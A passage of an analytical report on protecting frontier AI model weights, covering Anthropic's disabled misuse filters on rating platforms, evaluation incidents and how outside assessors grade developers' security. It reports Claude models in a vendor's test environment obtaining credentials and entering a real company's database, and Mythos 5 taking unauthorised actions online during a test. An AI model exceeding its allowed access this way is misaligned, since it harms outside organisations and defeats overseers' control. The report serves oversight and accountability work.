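The August report also disclosed a much larger exposure that required no break-in. From May 2025 to April 2026, Anthropic's filters against biological weapons didn't run on the platforms where people talk to Claude and rate its answers for training. About 50,000 people had access to these platforms, and they generated around 133 million exchanges.

Outside vendors had vetted these people. According to Anthropic, many of the vendors could not have screened out even the less capable would-be weapon makers it worries about, and such a person could probably have got a job at one. The setting that turned off the filters also turned off the logs reviewers would have used to find misuse.

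Anthropic later had Claude Sonnet 5 check every message people had sent during this period. It flagged 1,197 transcripts as high-risk, of which 757 came from Anthropic's own teams. Of the other 440, 378 came from deliberate attempts to test the safeguards. Staff read the remaining 62, along with 30 of the test transcripts, and found no clearly concerning misuse. The weights were not exposed, because the workers could only converse with the model. But Anthropic concluded that it was now more likely to have similar problems it did not know about.

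This shows the risk of leaving background checks to other companies. A large cloud host may vet its technicians much more carefully than a data-labelling vendor vets temporary workers, but a developer can't assume this without checking. In its February Risk Report, Anthropic had not considered these platforms as a possible source of risk. The Code would not have required background checks on the 50,000 workers, because their work gave them no access to the weights.

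### Models that got out of a vendor's test environment

On 30 July 2026 Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to three organisations' systems from a vendor's test environment. The vendor was Irregular, the security company that wrote the paper on confidential computing with Anthropic. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that this happened in six of the 141,006 test runs reviewed. Anthropic had told the models that they had no internet access, but they had it because of a misunderstanding between the two companies.

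The models obtained login credentials and, in the most serious case, got into a database with several hundred rows of a real company's data. Anthropic said no model had copied itself out or deliberately tried to escape, and that the test machines had no access to its sensitive internal systems. So there is no sign that the weights were at risk.

The earliest incidents dated from April, but neither company noticed them until late July, when a disclosure by OpenAI prompted Anthropic to look. Anthropic had the records of the test runs but generally reviewed only a sample of them, after the fact. A developer has much less evidence about whether a host's staff have copied a file, because the host keeps most of the relevant records.

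Ofonagoro (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic, and Meta AI Breaches Shared the Same Testing Vendor*, reported that incidents at all three developers involved the same vendor. One vendor with weak security can therefore harm several competitors at once. So can a cloud host that serves several developers' models, but the host, unlike the testing vendor, may hold their weights.

US Representative Greg Casar asked Anthropic for more information in August. In a follow-up letter, his office complained that Anthropic had not fully answered several questions, including whether these three incidents were the only ones and whether anyone had warned the company beforehand. His office also asked which internal systems a compromised model could reach, which would matter more for the weights than anything that happened at Irregular.

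In a separate case, Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions on the internet during a test by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that had deliberately given it internet access. Information security protocols like those the Code requires are usually designed to keep unauthorised people away from sensitive information, so an evaluator could have excellent protocols and still fail to keep a model inside its test environment.

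### What Anthropic changed

Anthropic paused external cybersecurity tests of unreleased models. It resumed them after asking every organisation that tests such models with reduced cyber safeguards to commit to a set of practices. Under these practices, test environments should have no internet access by default, and someone should verify this before each evaluation. Testers should keep the model's API keys outside the environment, monitor the model continuously, and end any run in which it goes beyond its assigned targets.

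These practices mainly protect other people from the model. Keeping the keys separate also makes unauthorised use harder, but the practices do not include background checks on evaluators' staff. Anthropic promised "more rigorous assurance work with the vendors we rely on" but did not say what it would check.

Anthropic also wrote that evaluation environments increasingly need "the same security standard as any other system our models run in", and that vendors' infrastructure needs the same extra monitoring and hardening as its own. This comes close to calling for equivalent protection, which the current Responsible Scaling Policy does not clearly require of the hosts that hold the weights. But Anthropic presented this as a lesson from the incidents and did not commit to it.

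In a security drive that began in early April, Anthropic reduced the number of people and automated programs with standing access to its own systems that contain weights or customer data. This leaves fewer accounts for a thief to hijack. But it may not reduce the number of people Anthropic excludes as sophisticated insiders, because its 2025 definition also covered anyone who could request temporary access. Anthropic did not say how many accounts it had removed, or whether any belonged to contractors or to its hosts' staff.

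## How outside assessors judge the gaps

Several outside groups grade or compare developers' safety frameworks. All of them consider security in some form, but copies of the weights on partners' machines barely appear in their results.

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (July 2026) covers companies' safety work as a whole. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*, by Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) for the French non-profit SaferAI, grades only the frameworks. Stein-Perlman's (2025) scorecard, AI Lab Watch, tracked what AI companies were doing about safety. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) quotes the policies side by side without grading them.

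| Assessor and latest date | Method | Result on weight security | Copies held by partners |
|---|---|---|---|
| Future of Life Institute, July 2026 | Seven experts give nine companies letter grades, using 37 indicators | No separate grade | No indicator mentions them |
| Stelling and colleagues, March 2026 | Researchers score 12 frameworks from 0 to 100% on 65 criteria | Amazon 74%, Microsoft 49%, Anthropic and OpenAI 40%, Meta 10%, xAI 0% | Absent from the explanation of these scores |
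| Stein-Perlman, September 2025 | Percentages for seven companies, using public information | Google DeepMind 5%, Anthropic 3%, the other five 0% | The headline criterion does not mention them |
| METR, December 2025 | Excerpts from 12 policies under nine headings | 11 of the 12 include security measures | Quotes Anthropic's clause but does not compare companies on this point |

Two of these assessments are limited by their dates. Stein-Perlman stopped maintaining AI Lab Watch in September 2025. Semafor's *AI risk management practices are severely lacking* (2025) reported on SaferAI's ratings in July 2025, when SaferAI was already using 65 criteria. SaferAI updated its ratings again in July 2026, but the scores in the table come from the paper, which predates that update.

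### How the assessors treat missing information

The Future of Life Institute says it can't assess how much companies invest in protecting model weights, because they rarely disclose it. Instead, it looks at how companies assess the cybersecurity risks of their models. A company could assess those risks well and still keep its weights in a poorly guarded data centre.

The nearest indicator is Risk Treatment, which includes controlling access to models. For each indicator, the institute gives its reviewers a summary of what every company has published. Google's entry for Risk Treatment lists its security levels, while OpenAI's and Meta's are mostly about preventing misuse by users. Reviewers then grade a whole area at once and decide for themselves how much each indicator counts, so it is impossible to tell how much security influenced any grade. For safety frameworks, they gave Anthropic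 a B-, OpenAI a C+, Google DeepMind a C, Meta a C- and xAI a D.

Stelling and colleagues, by contrast, mark companies down for what they leave out. They take each framework at face value and score a phrase such as "we may consider" lower than a firm commitment. Amazon scored highest on security measures because it describes them over nearly three pages and names its encryption standards. xAI scored zero because it said only that it had appropriate standards and didn't describe them. METR, however, counts the same passage as a weight-security measure, and quotes xAI's claim that the standards would stop a motivated attacker without state backing.

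The SaferAI paper has a separate criterion for whether a company defines how secure the weights must be. OpenAI got 10 per cent, the lowest score highlighted in the paper, because it does not state what level of security is enough. Google and Meta each got 75 per cent. Google earned much of its credit by citing RAND's levels, although it does not adopt RAND's rule on suppliers. The top score, 90 per cent, went to G42, an Abu Dhabi company whose framework SaferAI had helped to write, as the paper discloses.

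Security has little influence on the total scores. Under the weightings in the paper's appendix, the two groups of criteria on protecting model weights make up about 6 per cent of a company's total. Anthropic scored 34 per cent, the highest of the twelve companies. Matching Amazon on security measures would have raised its score by about 1.5 percentage points, and a promise about partners could add only a fraction of that.

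Amazon and Microsoft have the best scores for security measures, and both host Claude, but their frameworks cover only their own models. Amazon's framework, which got the highest mark, therefore doesn't apply to the copy of Claude in its data centres, though much of the security it describes should protect that copy too.

Under Stein-Perlman's much harder test, companies should prepare to protect their weights and code "even from top-priority operations by the top cyber-capable institutions" by the time AI massively speeds up research. That is close to RAND's SL5, which RAND considered out of reach in 2024. The test is reasonable as a long-term target, but five of seven companies score zero and the best scores 5 per cent, so the results can't distinguish a developer with strict terms for its hosts from one with none.

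Overall rankings also vary with the method. Stelling and colleagues gave Meta 21 per cent and Google DeepMind 20. They note that AI Lab Watch gave Google DeepMind 20 per cent and Meta 5. They attribute the difference to their focus on explicit commitments, since Google's framework relies more on discretionary wording and they gave no credit for research or for reports on individual models. None of these scores measures how hard it would be to steal a model. FAR.AI's security leaderboard ranks models by what it would cost an attacker to jailbreak them, according to *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), so it doesn't measure the difficulty of theft either.

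### The clause that no one scored

METR came closest to noticing the issue of partners. The weight security section of its comparison quotes Anthropic's 2025 clause on partners' environments, the only passage in that section that mentions partners. But none of the comparison's nine headings covers partners, so it does not point out that Anthropic was unusual in mentioning them. METR published the comparison on 9 December 2025, and Anthropic dropped the clause eleven weeks later. METR's index, *Published company policies*, lists each version of Anthropic's policy up to 3.4, so readers can find the change by comparing the texts themselves.

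The Future of Life Institute graded version 3.2, which no longer contained the clause on partners. Its reviewers harshly criticized Anthropic's retreat from its earlier promise to pause development if safeguards fell short, and one thought the retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board". The institute's summary of their views on frameworks discusses that promise at length but does not mention the removed clause. This is understandable, since a promise to stop building a dangerous model matters more than one about who documents a host's security. Anthropic's framework kept the best grade even though the company had removed its most direct public commitment on partners.

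Stelling and colleagues graded version 2.2, which still had the clause. They gave Anthropic 40 per cent for security measures, crediting its detailed ASL-2 rules on matters such as suppliers, offices and staff, and criticising its ASL-3 rules for describing little more than outcomes. Their explanation doesn't mention the clause. If the clause didn't raise Anthropic's score, removing it wouldn't lower the score, and a developer that wants a better score has no reason to write one.

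There is a good argument for giving partners their own heading in these assessments. METR notes that safeguards against misuse work only while the weights are "securely within the possession of the developer". When a model is served from a partner's own accounts, the partner possesses that copy, so the condition isn't met in any ordinary sense. Every grade for a developer's monitoring, account checks or filters therefore depends on the partner's security.

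The Future of Life Institute's index also omits some hosts because it mainly selects companies with the most capable models. Its nine companies do not include Amazon or Microsoft, and it assesses Google as a developer rather than a host. A reader checking whether Claude's weights are safe will find a grade for Anthropic but nothing on two of Claude's three main hosts. RAND addresses hosts directly but grades no company, and Habryka's criticism concerned only Anthropic.

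None of the three recent assessments tests whether signatories keep the security commitments in the EU Code. The Future of Life Institute's indicator for the Code records only whether a company signed. The institute also shows reviewers the text of Commitment 6 next to each company's measures, but as context rather than as a marking scheme. METR prints the commitment below its excerpts without judging whether any company meets it. Stelling and colleagues note that their criteria resemble parts of the Code and suggest that future work could match the two more closely. The AI Office is much better placed to check compliance because it receives the signatories' Model Reports.

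### Whether secrecy should lower a score

The assessors disagree most about how to treat a company that says little. Stelling and colleagues concede that a company with strong security and a thin framework may score worse than one with weak security and a detailed framework. They accept this because they chose practices they think companies should document publicly. In their view, a framework exists so that outsiders can see in advance what a company will do and later check whether it did. They also recognise that detailed promises could expose a company to legal liability, but consider this part of being accountable.

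The Future of Life Institute is more cautious. It says it often can't tell poor transparency from poor practice, because companies control what they disclose. It decided that the public evidence on weight security was too limited to compare companies. This avoids penalizing a company for sensible secrecy, but it also means that a company faces no penalty for withholding information.

Developers can have good reason to keep details about their hosts secret, because a thief could use information about which data centres hold a model, which controls each host has yet to install, and which contractor can open the server room. Anthropic seems to take this view, judging by the redactions in its August Risk Report and its refusal to discuss specific partnerships. Contracts with hosts also contain commercial terms that neither side wants rivals to see.

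But this argument doesn't cover every omission. A developer could state that its security promise applies to every copy, that hosts must stop the same attackers as the developer does, that hosts' technicians and executives count as insiders, and that someone checks once a year. None of these statements would help a thief get into a building. Anthropic published a clause of roughly this kind in 2025. Amazon has published far more about its servers than any framework would need, though it sells security and so has a commercial reason to describe it.

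Publishing a list of attackers whom the developer can't stop is harder to justify, because those attackers could learn from it that they might succeed, though Anthropic does publish one. Publishing the current results of security tests at a named host is harder still to justify, and a company has good reason to withhold them until it has fixed the problems.

It therefore seems fair to mark a developer down for not stating what its partners must do, but not for leaving out how each partner does it. The SaferAI paper's criterion on security measures instead rewards precise descriptions of controls, which is why Amazon scored so well. A developer could earn most of those points without mentioning its hosts.

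Another weakness of scoring promises is that companies can break them. Stelling and colleagues give the example of xAI, which released Grok 4 without a model card even though it had committed in its framework to sharing evaluation results. They also warn that public grading may encourage companies to make strong commitments mainly for their reputation. A company could easily add a clause on partners for this purpose, since almost nobody outside the company could check it.

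Private questionnaires are a partial workaround. Five of the nine companies answered the Future of Life Institute's survey in 2026: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Z.ai. xAI did not respond, for the first time since the index began. A company could use such a survey to say whether its contracts require equivalent protection, without naming a host or describing any controls. But the institute publishes the answers and has to assume they are true, so someone else would still need to check the contracts.

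### What an independent audit could settle

An auditor can read confidential documents, inspect systems and then publish a conclusion that leaves out the sensitive details. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in a similar exercise for METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), a pilot assessment of the risk that AI agents working inside the companies might act against their developers' wishes. METR stated that, except where the report notes otherwise, the companies had redacted nothing important to its conclusions.

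The pilot's format would also suit an assessment of weight theft, though that was not its subject. Inspection can also find problems that no policy document would reveal. In March 2026, METR reported that one of its staff had spent three weeks attacking some of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security systems, with the company's cooperation, and had found several new vulnerabilities.

With access to both the developer and the host, an auditor could answer most of the factual questions that the frameworks leave open:

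- whether the contract contains a flow-down, and which attackers the host has to stop
- whether the host's technicians and executives count as insiders
- who controls the key that decrypts the weights, and whether a machine must pass attestation to get it
- whether the developer's list of copies matches what the host actually stores
- what the developer has done to check the host's security, and how recently.

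A published summary could give each answer in a sentence or two without identifying a data centre. For the technical part, the auditor could start from RAND's 2024 report. According to Irregular's summary, *Securing AI Model Weights*, the report identifies 38 ways of attacking the weights and estimates how feasible each would be for different kinds of attacker. The auditor could assess each attack against a copy at the host and a copy on the developer's own systems. If some attackers could succeed only at the host, the host's protection is not equivalent to the developer's.

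Developers promise little outside verification of their weight security. Stelling and colleagues found that only Anthropic and OpenAI referred to any outside verification that this security was good enough, and gave each 25 per cent for it. Anthropic scored 75 per cent on external audits in general, although its yearly review covered only procedure. G42 scored higher for promising annual external audits, but these are also meant to verify compliance with its framework. None of the twelve companies promised to let outside evaluators who test their models report findings without interference. A security audit would have the same problem if the developer could suppress an unfavourable summary.

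Outside auditors have more trouble getting access to hosts than to developers. Anthropic can show an auditor its own records, but only Amazon can let one into its server halls. Amazon can give that access to an auditor it hires, but the audit may then leave out the threats that concern Anthropic. NCC Group, for example, examined Amazon's own claims about Nitro and had no reason to examine whether Amazon could stop the attackers on Anthropic's list. For an audit to be useful, both companies would have to agree on its scope, and the developer would have to make that agreement a condition of its contract with the host.

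The auditor must also be independent. Reviewers for the Future of Life Institute complained that outside testing of models is less independent when the developer pays for it, and a security audit would probably be paid work too. Few firms have the right skills. Irregular, whose chief executive co-wrote the RAND report, would be well qualified to audit Anthropic's hosts, but its past work with Anthropic would create a conflict of interest.

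Even a good audit would not settle which attackers a developer ought to stop. Under Anthropic's 2025 policy, an auditor who counted a host's staff among the insiders the policy excludes could have found the company compliant, while another who shared Habryka's reading could have found a breach on the same evidence. The auditor would need to state which reading the audit used. An audit could also establish whether an executive acting with a few colleagues would be able to take the weights, though not whether an executive will ever intend to. Anthropic's public replies left the question of ability, which Habryka had raised, unresolved.

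An audit can also go out of date, because the host can change its staff, software or buildings the month after the auditor's visit. Attestation and regular repeat visits would reduce this problem. But no audit can prove that the weights are still secret, since a thief may already have copied them unnoticed.
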